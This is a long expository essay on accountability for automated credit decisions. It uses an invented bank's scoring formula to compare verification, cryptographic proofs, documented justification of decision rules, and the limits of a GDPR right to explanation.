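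Design-based understanding comes from asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. If the system causes a known harm, one can also ask whether every alternative would have caused it. The bank's staff should be able to say why a missed payment lowers the score by 8 points and why the threshold is 50. Even when nobody can read the model, people chose the training data, the outcome to predict and the threshold.

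Kroll says that information about design decisions is always available. That seems optimistic, since he also calls poorly documented development "remarkably common" and complains that popular fast-moving methods discourage programmers from thinking about people outside the project. He advises scepticism about any undocumented system that significantly affects people. He later developed the idea in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), which calls for records that connect how a system was built, and what it did, to the goals of those who govern it.

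Outcome-based understanding comes from measurement. The bank can compare its predictions with actual repayments, and it should keep doing so because a relationship learned in good years may disappear in a recession. Measurement also matters after a correction. Kroll imagines a credit score that underrates members of a minority group. Adding points for everyone in the group might lead to loans for people who cannot repay them, and the resulting defaults could leave the group worse off.

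Outsiders can do some of this measurement without the operator's help, but they learn less than someone with access to the design. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) rank tests that use only inputs and outputs as the least powerful way to examine software. They cite a study in which changing a user's gender changed the job advertisements the user saw, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism.

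American bank supervisors already recommend both kinds of review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, divides model validation into three parts. Reviewers assess the model's "conceptual soundness", meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. They also compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor whether it keeps working as conditions change. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes should challenge the results. For some models, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures may be more practical than an assessment of the underlying theory, so validators can use explanation methods as well.

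This is a working version of what Kroll wants, but it would do little for a refused applicant. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. It excludes generative and agentic AI, systems that write text or carry out tasks by themselves. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank may lose very little by wrongly turning away a few good customers.

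### Specifications, tests and assurance cases

All checking of this kind starts from a specification. In safety-critical fields such as aviation, engineers write down invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, moving a pilot's control must always produce a certain response in the wing. From this they derive more detailed requirements, such as having several motors drive each moving surface so that the others can take over if one fails. The bank's invariants might be that the applicant's religion never affects the score and that an extra missed payment never raises it.

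Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, and validation checks more broadly whether the system suits its purpose. Verification should catch the programmer's error of typing 8 points instead of 4. If the program is correct but the score does not predict repayment, the system fails validation. Kroll adds that the operator must be able to demonstrate the results to other people.

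The usual way to verify a program is to run test cases and compare the answers with the specification. Testing checks only the cases somebody tried. If every test applicant had a clean record, the wrong deduction would never show up.

Formal verification avoids this limit by proving mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. For the bank's formula, the proof that an extra missed payment never raises the score takes one line. With income *i* and *m* missed payments,

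f(i, m + 1) − f(i, m) = −8

whatever *i* and *m* are. Proofs about real software are long and expensive. Kroll and colleagues report that Airbus uses them for flight software and that researchers have verified the core of an operating system. They warn that a proof normally shows only that the program matches its specification, which may itself be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy.

An assurance case brings the evidence together in a structured argument. In its case, the bank might claim that its score is fit for deciding small consumer loans. Besides repayment figures and tests of the program, it would need evidence that the payment records belong to the right customers, such as a sample of checked entries, and that staff correct errors promptly. The bank lends only to people who score 50 or above, so it would need other evidence about lower scores, perhaps from loans it made before it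 adopted the threshold. A sceptical expert should look for this sort of weakness. An applicant would get little from reading the document and has to rely on the expert.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, the "Validity Case", for claims about people. An employer might have a system that accurately predicts how long employees stay, take a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and reject the application. The accuracy figures support the forecast but not the judgement of character, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. A Validity Case would have to state the claim the employer actually relies on, the evidence for it and the uses that evidence supports. It would also specify what happens if the evidence fails, which could include withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions. An engineer's assurance case need not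 include this last provision for the people affected.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An assurance case requires the operator to show somebody the evidence, but the bank may want to keep its formula secret, and its customers want their finances kept private. Kroll and colleagues describe how cryptography can help an operator prove some facts without disclosing the rule or the data. Their main aim is "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation decides every case under rules it announced in advance and applies consistently.

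The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank feeds its formula *m* and a random number *r* into a standard function and publishes the result:

c = Commit(m; r)

Nobody can work out the formula from *c*, and the bank cannot find a different formula that produces the same *c*. In a dispute, the bank gives *m* and *r* to the court, which repeats the calculation. A match proves that the bank had this formula when it published *c* and has not altered it since. Kroll and colleagues suggest that if the bank refuses to hand over *r* or claims to have lost it, the court could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the bank, as courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

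To show that it used the formula it committed to, the bank also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank publishes three commitments: A to its formula, B to the applicant's data and C to the decision. It then proves that applying the formula in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If A is the same for every applicant, the bank has used one formula for everybody. The bank can also prove particular properties, such as that a different gender would not have changed the applicant's score. Over time, the commitments and proofs form an audit log that the public can check.

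Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 residence permits a year. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Publishing the software would not have made the draw verifiable, because the software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, and because the applicants' identities had to stay private.

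In the proposed redesign, the department publishes commitments to the software and the applications. It generates all its random numbers from a single starting value, or seed, which it could choose partly at a public ceremony. After the draw, it proves that the committed software, applied to the committed applications, produced the announced winners. Every applicant can check the proof without seeing anyone else's application.

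Proving that the list contains only real applicants is harder, because an insider could add invented ones before the draw. The second loan applicant has the same problem. The bank could prove that it applied its rule correctly to a record with two missed payments, and the proof would be valid even though one of those missed payments belongs to someone else.

| Tool | What it can establish | Whom it can convince | What it leaves open |
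|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the right answers in the cases tried | Anyone who can repeat the tests | All other cases |
| Formal verification | The program has a stated property for every input | Anyone who can check the proof, or trusts someone who did | Whether the specification is the right one |
| Commitment | A rule or record existed by a certain date and has not changed | A court or regulator, once the operator opens it | Whether the operator used it |
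| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed rule and data lead to the committed decision | Affected people or the public, without disclosure | Whether the data are true and the rule lawful |
| Assurance case | There are good grounds for thinking the system suits its purpose | An expert with access to the evidence | Anything the expert overlooks |

### How far the proofs reach for machine learning

In 2017, Kroll and colleagues noted that machine learning makes their approach harder, because no designer writes the rule that a proof would check. Policymakers would have to name the properties they want, and developers would have to design systems that can be proved to have them. Since then, researchers have learned to prove that a model produced a given output, that a stated training procedure produced the model, and that the model has certain properties.

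The most relevant advance for lenders is *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted-tree models. Repeating the whole training inside a proof would take too much computation, so the method starts from the finished trees. It sends every training record through each tree, adds up the statistics at every branch and checks that each branch divides the records in the best available way.

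They tried it on records of about 30,000 credit card customers, with a model of 100 trees. The proof took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. To make the proof possible, their version of XGBoost rounds numbers in a fixed way, which changed its accuracy by no more than 1%.

A bank that retrains its model a few times a year can spare half an hour for the proof. But the two sides have to exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces a regulator who takes part but not the general public. It also doesn't show that the training data the bank committed to is accurate. If thousands of payment records were wrong, the bank could still prove that it had trained the model correctly on them.

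Proofs for language models take much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how they work. The prover rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Much of that calculation consists of long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck can confirm a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the prover answers with a short formula, and the remaining problem halves in size. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover who lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of them. Checking is therefore quick, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network.

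Proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with new data, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system on a model with 7 billion parameters, where the proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own method cuts the check to about 12 milliseconds, but does not rest on cryptographic assumptions alone. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, which would be fast enough for many uses.

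Other ways to check a calculation take less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The operator can run the model on a secure chip, if people trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can run the same model and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest. A regulator with legal power to inspect the bank's model could run it again. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the person who wants assurance has no right to see the model, as is usually true of a refused applicant.

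Researchers can also prove claims about fairness. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness measure from a model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, then proves that the result is correct. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) certifies that a scoring model meets a fairness measure on a chosen set of data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, caution that certificates based on data the provider saw beforehand may not hold for new cases, so auditors need independent test data. Someone also has to decide which measure of fairness to certify.

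### Standards that resist specification

The main objection to demanding evidence of correct operation is that the law often requires decisions to be fair, reasonable or proportionate, and nobody can write a complete specification of those words. Engineers can prove that a lender approves men and women at equal rates, but equal approval rates are only one interpretation of fairness. If the lender writes its own specification, it may choose an undemanding one and then produce strong evidence of meeting it.

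In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) responds to the proposals of Kroll and colleagues by arguing that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Suppose employers in one district often pay wages late, so people there miss more loan payments. The bank could prove that it applies the same formula to everyone and still turn away many people who would repay once their wages arrived. No constraint the bank defines in advance can guarantee that it has dealt with every such problem.

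Kroll and colleagues concede much of the objection. They tell computer scientists not to expect a complete specification of fairness from lawmakers. Legislators may settle on vague wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise. They may also want a law to cover situations they cannot foresee, or to leave room for experiment. Courts then work out the meaning case by case.

They propose designing systems for review after the fact. The specification must ensure that the operator fixes its rule in advance, applies it consistently and keeps evidence of what it did, but it need not define fairness. If a court later finds it unreasonable to count payments missed because of late wages, the bank's log will contain the rule and the data for every affected applicant. Unlike an explanation sent to one applicant, this record lets the bank correct the rule and decide all those cases again,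 including those of people who never complained.

Kroll and colleagues also want lawmakers to be more precise. Software applies one interpretation of a law to everyone for as long as it runs. If the law is vague, a programmer with no public mandate may choose that interpretation. They suggest that agencies publish guidance for developers, that drafters put some narrow rules inside a broad standard, and that software come with an expiry date to force a review.

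American discrimination law gives organisations another reason to settle such questions early. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' test because of their racial pattern. The court did not object to considering fairness when designing a test. Kroll and colleagues infer that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards may be legally riskier than designing it to avoid discrimination.

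Review after the fact still requires a judge who can assess the rule. That is easy with the bank's formula, but if the model were hundreds of boosted trees, the log would preserve a rule that no judge can read. The court would then need an explanation of the rule, or at least expert evidence about how it treats different people. Kroll would direct the judge to the design decisions and the outcomes. These should often be enough to judge a policy, but they may not show why the model refused a particular applicant.

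Even a well-designed system will sometimes harm people. For these cases, Kroll proposes a law of software malpractice modelled on medicine, where doctors are not liable for every bad result but can be punished for falling below a standard of care. A mistake would count as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided it. His examples include failing to make a system's results reproducible when they should be, but he admits that what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". If the second applicant sued, the bank's records might prove that it matched payments to customers by name alone, but the court would have no settled standard for deciding whether that was negligent.

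## The case for demanding justification of the decision rule

Of the two applicants with the same record, the one who really did miss two payments has no mistake to report, because the record is accurate and the program computes the formula the bank approved. This applicant knows that each missed payment lowers the score by 8 points, but can still ask why it is 8 and not 4. "Missed payments: −12" does not answer that, nor does a test showing that the program subtracts correctly. Some legal scholars think this is the question the law most needs answered, and they want organisations to justify their rules as well as describe them.

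### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot sensibly explain why they should hold.

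Four mathematical properties affect how easily a person can follow a model. In a linear model, an extra unit of an input always changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more of an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of inputs. The bank's score is linear, monotonic and continuous, and it has two inputs, so the applicant can work out in advance what any change would do. Removing inscrutability lets people predict the output in this way, but it does not tell them why the bank uses this formula.

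A real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980 gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half got 30 points, and those who had stayed up to about three and a half years got 27. Applicants had to stay for seven and a half years to reach 39 again. Selbst and Barocas cite the system as an example of complexity, but this part of it is easy to read. It is harder to see why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has lived in the same place for three years. The pattern may have been real, but applicants could not have found out whether it was by reading the published points.

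The bank's deduction is partly intuitive. Most people would agree that missed payments are a bad sign, but few have any sense of how bad. The formula treats one missed payment as equal to 16,000 euros of yearly income, and neither common sense nor the formula can show that this rate is right.

Post-hoc methods have the same limit, because they also describe the model. Selbst and Barocas find that the law generally requires no more than such a description. US credit notices, for instance, need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Selbst and Barocas also don't expect restricting models to causes to help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as the correlations.

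### What intuition catches and what it misses

People who know a rule but not the reasons for it usually judge it by intuition, which can work very well. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. The asthma patients in the data had done better, but only because they came to hospital earlier and received faster, more intensive treatment.

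Selbst and Barocas then ask how a doctor would judge the model if it had linked survival to skin cancer instead. The link could be an accident of the data or a discovery, and the doctor could not tell which by intuition. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody expected, so a reviewer who rejects every odd pattern will reject some of its best results.

This problem has come up in employment. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would make it unlawful to use such a pattern if doing so disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could explain the connection. Selbst and Barocas object that some legitimate but unknown trait might explain both the choice of browser and the length of employment.

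People who rely on intuition also accept bad rules that sound sensible, and these mistakes are harder to notice. One experiment with LIME showed that a program meant to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. People can easily explain the error by saying that wolves live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect that the story would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped.

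One anecdote does not show how often intuition misleads reviewers, but intuition could also mislead them about the bank's formula. If a programmer had typed 8 points instead of the approved 4, the wrong number would have seemed as reasonable as the right one.

### Recording the choices behind a model

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document the choices they made and why. The documents should cover the project's aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its output.

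The aims matter because the same prediction can support very different rules. Suppose that a loan earns the bank 1,000 euros if the customer repays and costs it 5,000 euros if the customer defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank's average gain is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p = 1,000 − 6,000p

This is positive as long as *p* is below one in six, so a bank that wants to maximize profit will lend up to that point. A bank that wants as few defaults as possible will stop sooner, while a credit union with a mission to serve poorer members may go further and accept some losses. All three could use the same accurate model, and testing its accuracy would not show which threshold is right.

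For the 8-point deduction, the documents might show that the developers considered treating missed payments differently when late wages were the cause, but decided that checking each case would cost too much. A court could then decide whether that reason was good enough. Without the documents, it might never learn that the bank had considered the alternative.

Selbst and Barocas illustrate the difference with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender uses social media data that predict default reliably, although nobody knows why, and its model turns down a disproportionate number of Black applicants. They assume that the American doctrine of disparate impact applies, under which a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group is unlawful unless the business shows that it needs the practice. Even a necessary practice is unlawful if an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative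 exists.

The applicants' lawyer asks the lender's engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and she can answer only that the data show a connection. If the law required an intuitive connection, the lender would lose. But the documents might show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including them reduced the racial disparity. Banning the data would then harm the people the law is supposed to protect. Or the documents might show that more intuitive data would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas find that defence harder to assess and would let the courts weigh it case by case.

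Selbst and Barocas suggest two ways to give outsiders access to a model's documentation. Developers could publish an impact statement, as US agencies do for projects that affect the environment, or they could keep the documents private until a regulator or a court asks for them. Companies would prefer to keep them private, but that would not help an applicant who has no reason to suspect anything and so never sues. Selbst and Barocas also admit that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

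### Giving reasons while making the rule

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) examines what happens when an organisation has to give reasons for a rule while still making it. In large organisations, different people set the goals, write the criteria and apply them to individual cases. At a bank, these might be the board, the credit-risk team and the loan officers. They need to explain their choices to one another as well as to the public.

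Strandburg's model is the way US agencies make regulations. An agency usually has to publish a draft with its reasoning, invite comments, respond to the main criticisms and explain why it did not choose other options. Courts can later check the record for illogical reasoning or neglected factors. She expects a "show your work" effect, in which people who have to write out their reasoning notice the gaps in it, especially if critics will read it.

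An agency that uses an inscrutable model cannot publish the whole rule in readable form. But Strandburg points out that it can still explain a great deal:

- which parts of the decision it has automated
- which measurable outcome stands in for the thing it really wants to know
- which inputs the model uses
- how staff should combine the model's output with other information.

She would require agencies to publish all this, with no exception for trade secrets, and to record where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. The choice of which outcome to predict can by itself make a rule indefensible. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know the risk of a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime, which are an imprecise and biased substitute.

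How much staff need to understand depends on what they are allowed to do with the output. An official can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing the reasons for it. A judge who can depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account. Similarly, if a loan applicant with a score of 42 has just found a better job, a loan officer who can overrule the score needs to know whether it already reflects the new job.

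Design documents record what the developers thought about, so they are little help with anything they overlooked. In the pneumonia study, the researchers could have foreseen that the data on asthma would mislead a model, but they noticed only when they inspected a simpler, readable version. Their neural network was more accurate, but it may have contained other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Such oversights are a good reason to want decision rules that are readable as well as documented.

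Strandburg's proposal also fits public agencies better than banks, which do not have to invite public comment on their lending rules. She replies that the public still has an interest in private decisions that fundamentally affect people's lives, and that laws against discrimination already limit how companies may make them.

### How a conclusion was reached and how it is defended

Documents written for regulators and courts may never reach the refused applicant. Górski wants the applicant to receive a justification directly, and argues that the right to an explanation in EU law, including in the Consumer Credit Directive, should be read to require one.

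Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone actually reached a conclusion, which may involve hunches, moods and prejudices. The context of justification is how they defend it to other people. A scientist may get an idea from a dream but has to defend it with evidence, and a judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition but has to defend it with facts and law. Górski places a model's weights and the output of methods such as SHAP in the context of discovery.

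A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and connect them in a logical argument, and the applicant could dispute any step. The bank would have to apply its general defence of the rule to this applicant, for example by adding that an income of 36,000 euros is too low to offset the risk from two missed payments.

Brandes makes a similar comparison using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument, which shows where an ordinary explanation stops:

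| Part of the argument | In the bank's refusal |
|---|---|
| Data | An income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments |
| Warrant, the rule that leads from the data to the conclusion | The formula and the threshold of 50 |
| Backing, the support for the rule | Past customers' repayment records, the law on lending and the credit committee's approval |
| Qualifier, the limits of the conclusion | Some people who score 42 would repay |
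| Rebuttal, the conditions that would defeat it | The missed payments belong to someone else |

Attributions and counterfactuals deal with the data and the warrant, but someone who thinks 8 points is too harsh needs to see the backing. Brandes notes that nobody can contest a rule or an authority that was never recorded.

Górski's reading of the law has some support. In their guidelines, the European data protection regulators ask organisations to explain why they consider the data they use relevant. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, also concludes that people should be able to understand the "reasons, normative basis, and logic" of a decision. But it adds that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines specify what an explanation must contain, and Górski acknowledges that courts have often accepted general information about a system.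 His reading is therefore more a proposal than settled law.

As part of his case, he reports that lawyers who saw the output of LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it. This also supports the more modest reform of writing clearer explanations, and a plain counterfactual might be enough. The need to argue against the rule itself is a better reason to demand a justification.

### Reasons composed afterwards

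If a programmer typed 8 by mistake, the bank's staff could still write a plausible defence of deducting 8 points. Selbst and Barocas notice the same danger in their imaginary lawsuit. The engineer could have suggested that people tend to befriend others like themselves, so an applicant whose friends have poor credit is a worse risk. A court looking for an intuitive connection might have accepted this, although the engineer would have known that it might have little to do with the real pattern. Górski concedes that language models can already write "seemingly convincing" justifications, but he hopes to make them more reliable by adding logical rules that express expert knowledge.

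How damaging this is depends on the legal question. If a court is deciding whether 8 points is proportionate to the risk, a good argument is still good even if somebody thought of it later. But a later argument is irrelevant to whether the bank chose 8 points to exclude a particular group, and it may conceal the bank's real reason.

Dated records help answer the question about motive. The bank could publish a cryptographic commitment to its design documents, as Kroll and colleagues propose for decision rules, so that it could not rewrite them after a complaint. Developers who expect a court to read their documents may still write them with the court in mind. Strandburg, quoting another scholar's remark that "hypocrisy has a civilising force", thinks this pressure can be useful because it encourages organisations to choose rules they can defend.

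Reasons for a single refusal are also easier to invent than reasons for a rule. The bank can pick whichever reasons suit the case when it writes to one applicant. A defence of the 8-point deduction has to hold for everyone who missed a payment, so critics can look for people it does not fit, such as those whose employers paid them late. The objection is therefore more serious for Górski's individual letters than for the design documents that Selbst and Barocas want.

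### The comparison with human judges

Judges, too, may decide by instinct and find the legal reasons afterwards, yet people accept their authority. One could argue that it is unfair to expect more from a bank's model.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli argues that machines doing a human's job should, as a starting point, meet the same standards as humans. People usually explain decisions by citing beliefs and desires. A council might explain a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to protect nearby parks and believes the buildings would spoil them, and nobody expects an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks a similar explanation of a model is often enough for judging its decisions, provided the explanation is short enough to understand and predicts fairly reliably what the model will do in other cases. He adds that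 such explanations "merely purport to justify", so someone who knows the standards of good lending or sentencing still has to decide whether the reasons are good.

In one of Zerilli's examples, a program rates a prisoner as high-risk partly because of Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing. Knowing this would be enough to challenge the rating. But these are obviously bad reasons, and Selbst and Barocas agree that intuition can catch reasons like these. Zerilli's standard is less helpful with the credit system that gave newcomers 39 points, because no accepted principle of good lending settles whether newcomers deserve those points.

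Strandburg draws a different lesson from the comparison. In her view, institutions demand reasons from people precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to bias, and they don't expect an accurate report of anyone's thoughts. On this view, a justification can be useful even if it leaves out how the decision-maker reached the decision. This argument is about the purpose of giving reasons, though, and the research that Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite is mixed on whether reasons improve decisions.

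The comparison also leaves out that a judge's reasons have force partly because a judge who cannot find adequate reasons for a ruling can change it, and a higher court can overturn it. The bank's program will produce a score of 42 whatever the staff write in the letter. Górski compares the score to an expert's testimony. A Polish court may rely on an expert's opinion but is not bound by it, and cannot justify a judgment merely by reporting that an expert has decided. By the same reasoning, the bank should not be able to defend a refusal merely by citing the score. Somebody at the bank must then have the power to depart from the score, or to change the rule, when the reasons for it turn out to be poor.

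### How justification differs from evidence of correct operation

Kroll also wants organisations to record their design choices, so both positions would require many of the same documents. Someone looking for evidence of correct operation would use them to check whether the system meets its specification and suits its purpose, whereas someone looking for a justification would ask whether the specification and purpose are themselves acceptable.

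Selbst and Barocas give the example of a predatory lender that uses accurate predictions of default to find people in neglected communities who will accept high interest rates. If a customer has a 5% risk of defaulting on the same loan as before, the lender makes an average of 700 euros by charging 1,000 euros in interest, and 2,125 euros by charging 2,500 euros, although the customer's risk is the same. The program may be free of errors, the predictions accurate and the lender satisfied with the results. Selbst and Barocas note that one can condemn the practice without looking at the model.

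*Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes knowing why a decision was made from being able to challenge whether it was correct. The predatory lender's customers also need to be able to challenge the lender's standards, because its decisions may be correct by those standards.

A justification still depends on evidence. The bank's defence of the 8-point deduction assumes that people who miss payments default more often, and only repayment figures can show whether this is true and by how much. Someone with the authority to decide must still judge whether it is fair to count payments that people missed because their employers paid them late, since the figures cannot settle that. Scholars disagree about who should hear the bank's reasons. Górski would have the bank give them to the applicant. Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg cites, would have institutions justify their choices to regulators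 or other public bodies with real powers of oversight rather than to individuals.

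## The case against an individual right in data protection law

A right to the bank's reasons helps applicants only if the law covers their case and they can use the answer. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt both in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They accept that explanations have other uses, such as giving people a better mental picture of how a system works, but fear that searching the GDPR for a right to an explanation will at best distract from better remedies. In a shorter article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they restate the argument and call for a "right to better decisions" instead.

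### Decisions that the right does not cover

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and Edwards and Veale think very few decisions meet both conditions. Decisions in credit scoring, education and criminal justice are significant enough, but a person usually takes part in them, even if only nominally. If a loan officer at the invented bank looks at the score of 42 and clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that the article does not apply, so a bank that wants to avoid the article has a reason to add a nominal human step.

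The Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself where the lender draws strongly on it. The gap remains for organisations whose staff actually weigh the score against other information, although the score may still be the deciding factor against the applicant.

It is also unclear what counts as a decision. Edwards and Veale cite Latanya Sweeney's research on advertisements that offered help with criminal arrests and targeted "black-sounding" names. A single advertisement has no binding effect, and the person who sees it may ignore it, but thousands may harm a whole group. Scholars and regulators disagree about whether advertising can ever be significant in the legal sense. Edwards and Veale add that the law does not settle whether a decision has to be significant for the individual or for society.

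The GDPR also covers only personal data. A self-driving car may injure a pedestrian because of a calculation about traffic and road conditions that involves no personal data. Companies often build advertising profiles from data they say they have anonymized.

Even where Article 22 applies, Edwards and Veale find its structure paradoxical. Its main purpose is to let people refuse a solely automated decision rather than have it explained. It provides safeguards mostly when people cannot refuse, for instance because a bank needs the decision for a contract, and only a non-binding recital lists an explanation among these safeguards.

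They have more hope for Article 15, the right of access, which they think is not subject to all the limits of Article 22. In 2018 they were unsure whether it covered individual decisions, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since largely removed that doubt.

### Trade secrets and information that does not help

A recital of the GDPR protects trade secrets and intellectual property, though it adds that a company should not withhold everything on these grounds. A company may fear that explaining its model would give away its competitive advantage. Edwards and Veale suggest avoiding this with "pedagogical" explanations, which build a simpler model by observing the original from outside, as LIME does, rather than "decompositional" ones, which take the model apart. Pedagogical explanations can describe how the system behaves near one applicant's data without disclosing its internal workings. But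 they are also the kind most likely to be wrong about what the model did, so a company that protects its secrets this way may give applicants a less reliable explanation.

A complainant may also get an accurate explanation that doesn't answer their question. Edwards and Veale distinguish model-centric (global) explanations, such as the bank's formula and its error rates, from subject-centric (local) ones, such as "missed payments: −12". Subject-centric explanations are more promising for complainants but work less well when a decision depends on a great many inputs.

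Neither kind of explanation is likely to prove discrimination. Edwards and Veale expect most bias to be inadvertent, since few designers would write an illegal rule into their software. Such bias comes from patterns in the data, and researchers can struggle to detect it even with the whole data set. This objection is strong but has exceptions. The counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues computed for Black law students did expose the model's use of race, but only because race was one of the inputs. If a model had inferred race from postcodes and shopping habits, the counterfactuals would have shown the students only those inputs.

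The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that a right to an explanation leaves people dependent on experts. Applicants who cannot judge a bank's model have to trust the bank. Many would also need help to understand an explanation of the model, and they would have to trust whoever interprets it for them.

How much a person's lack of expertise matters depends on the explanation. Anyone can check the sentence "we counted two missed payments", but few people can tell whether a SHAP value used a sensible baseline. The alternatives to a right to an explanation depend on experts even more, since hardly any applicant could evaluate an assurance case or a zero-knowledge proof. Patients who sue a hospital have the same difficulty, and courts let them call their own expert. Someone has to pay for that expert, and the GDPR does not provide one.

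### Harms that no single case shows

Data protection law comes from human rights law and gives its remedies to individuals. Edwards and Veale argue that algorithmic harms typically arise from how systems classify groups, so victims may be unable to see the harm in their own files.

Suppose that 1,000 people from a district where employers often pay wages late apply to the invented bank, along with 1,000 people from elsewhere. The bank refuses 400 of the first group and 200 of the second. Every refused applicant receives an accurate letter, and the letters to both groups give much the same reason, that missed payments lowered the score. Even if all 600 refused applicants compared letters, they could not work out that the refusal rates were 40% and 20%, because they would not know how many people in each group the bank had approved. To learn whether the district's residents are riskier borrowers,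 they would also need repayment figures that only the bank has.

Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that focusing on how a system works obscures who has power over it. A bank chooses the formula, the data and the threshold, and an applicant who learns all three gains no influence over them. His example of a credit score that underrates a minority group also shows why a regulator needs figures for the whole group.

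People could in principle pool their individual rights. Edwards and Veale describe a similar effort during a British general election, when volunteers installed a tool called WhoTargetsMe that recorded the political advertisements they saw on social media. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the tool gave only a partial count. Edwards and Veale think it unrealistic to expect people who already struggle to exercise their own rights to organise a collective investigation as well. They also complained that the EU had no proper class actions, but it has since required its member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups, including over breaches of the GDPR.

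In response, Margot Kaminski proposes combining individual rights with oversight of the whole system. Each can supply the other with information. If several people from the same district complain that the bank penalised them for late wages, a regulator has a reason to ask for refusal rates by district, which it might otherwise never have thought to do. This works only if complaints reach someone who looks for patterns in them.

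### The transparency fallacy

Under an individual right, the affected person must discover the decision, request the information, understand it and complain. Edwards and Veale report that even ordinary requests for access to one's data take much time and persistence. In their experience, the people who use such requests effectively are mainly journalists and insiders, because they know how a company organises its data. Most other people have no legal aid, and the data protection authorities that should help them are short of staff and expertise.

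Some invented figures show why few people would make the effort. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people, 2% of them because of a mistake in their records, and that each wrongly refused person loses 500 euros by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. Before asking, an applicant does not know whether their own record is wrong, so the expected benefit of a request is

0.02 × 500 = 10 euros

If a bank wrongly refuses 200 applicants and they lose 100,000 euros between them, the average loss is 500 euros. Few people would spend an afternoon seeking an explanation over that amount, and if nobody asks, the bank never finds out about its mistakes.

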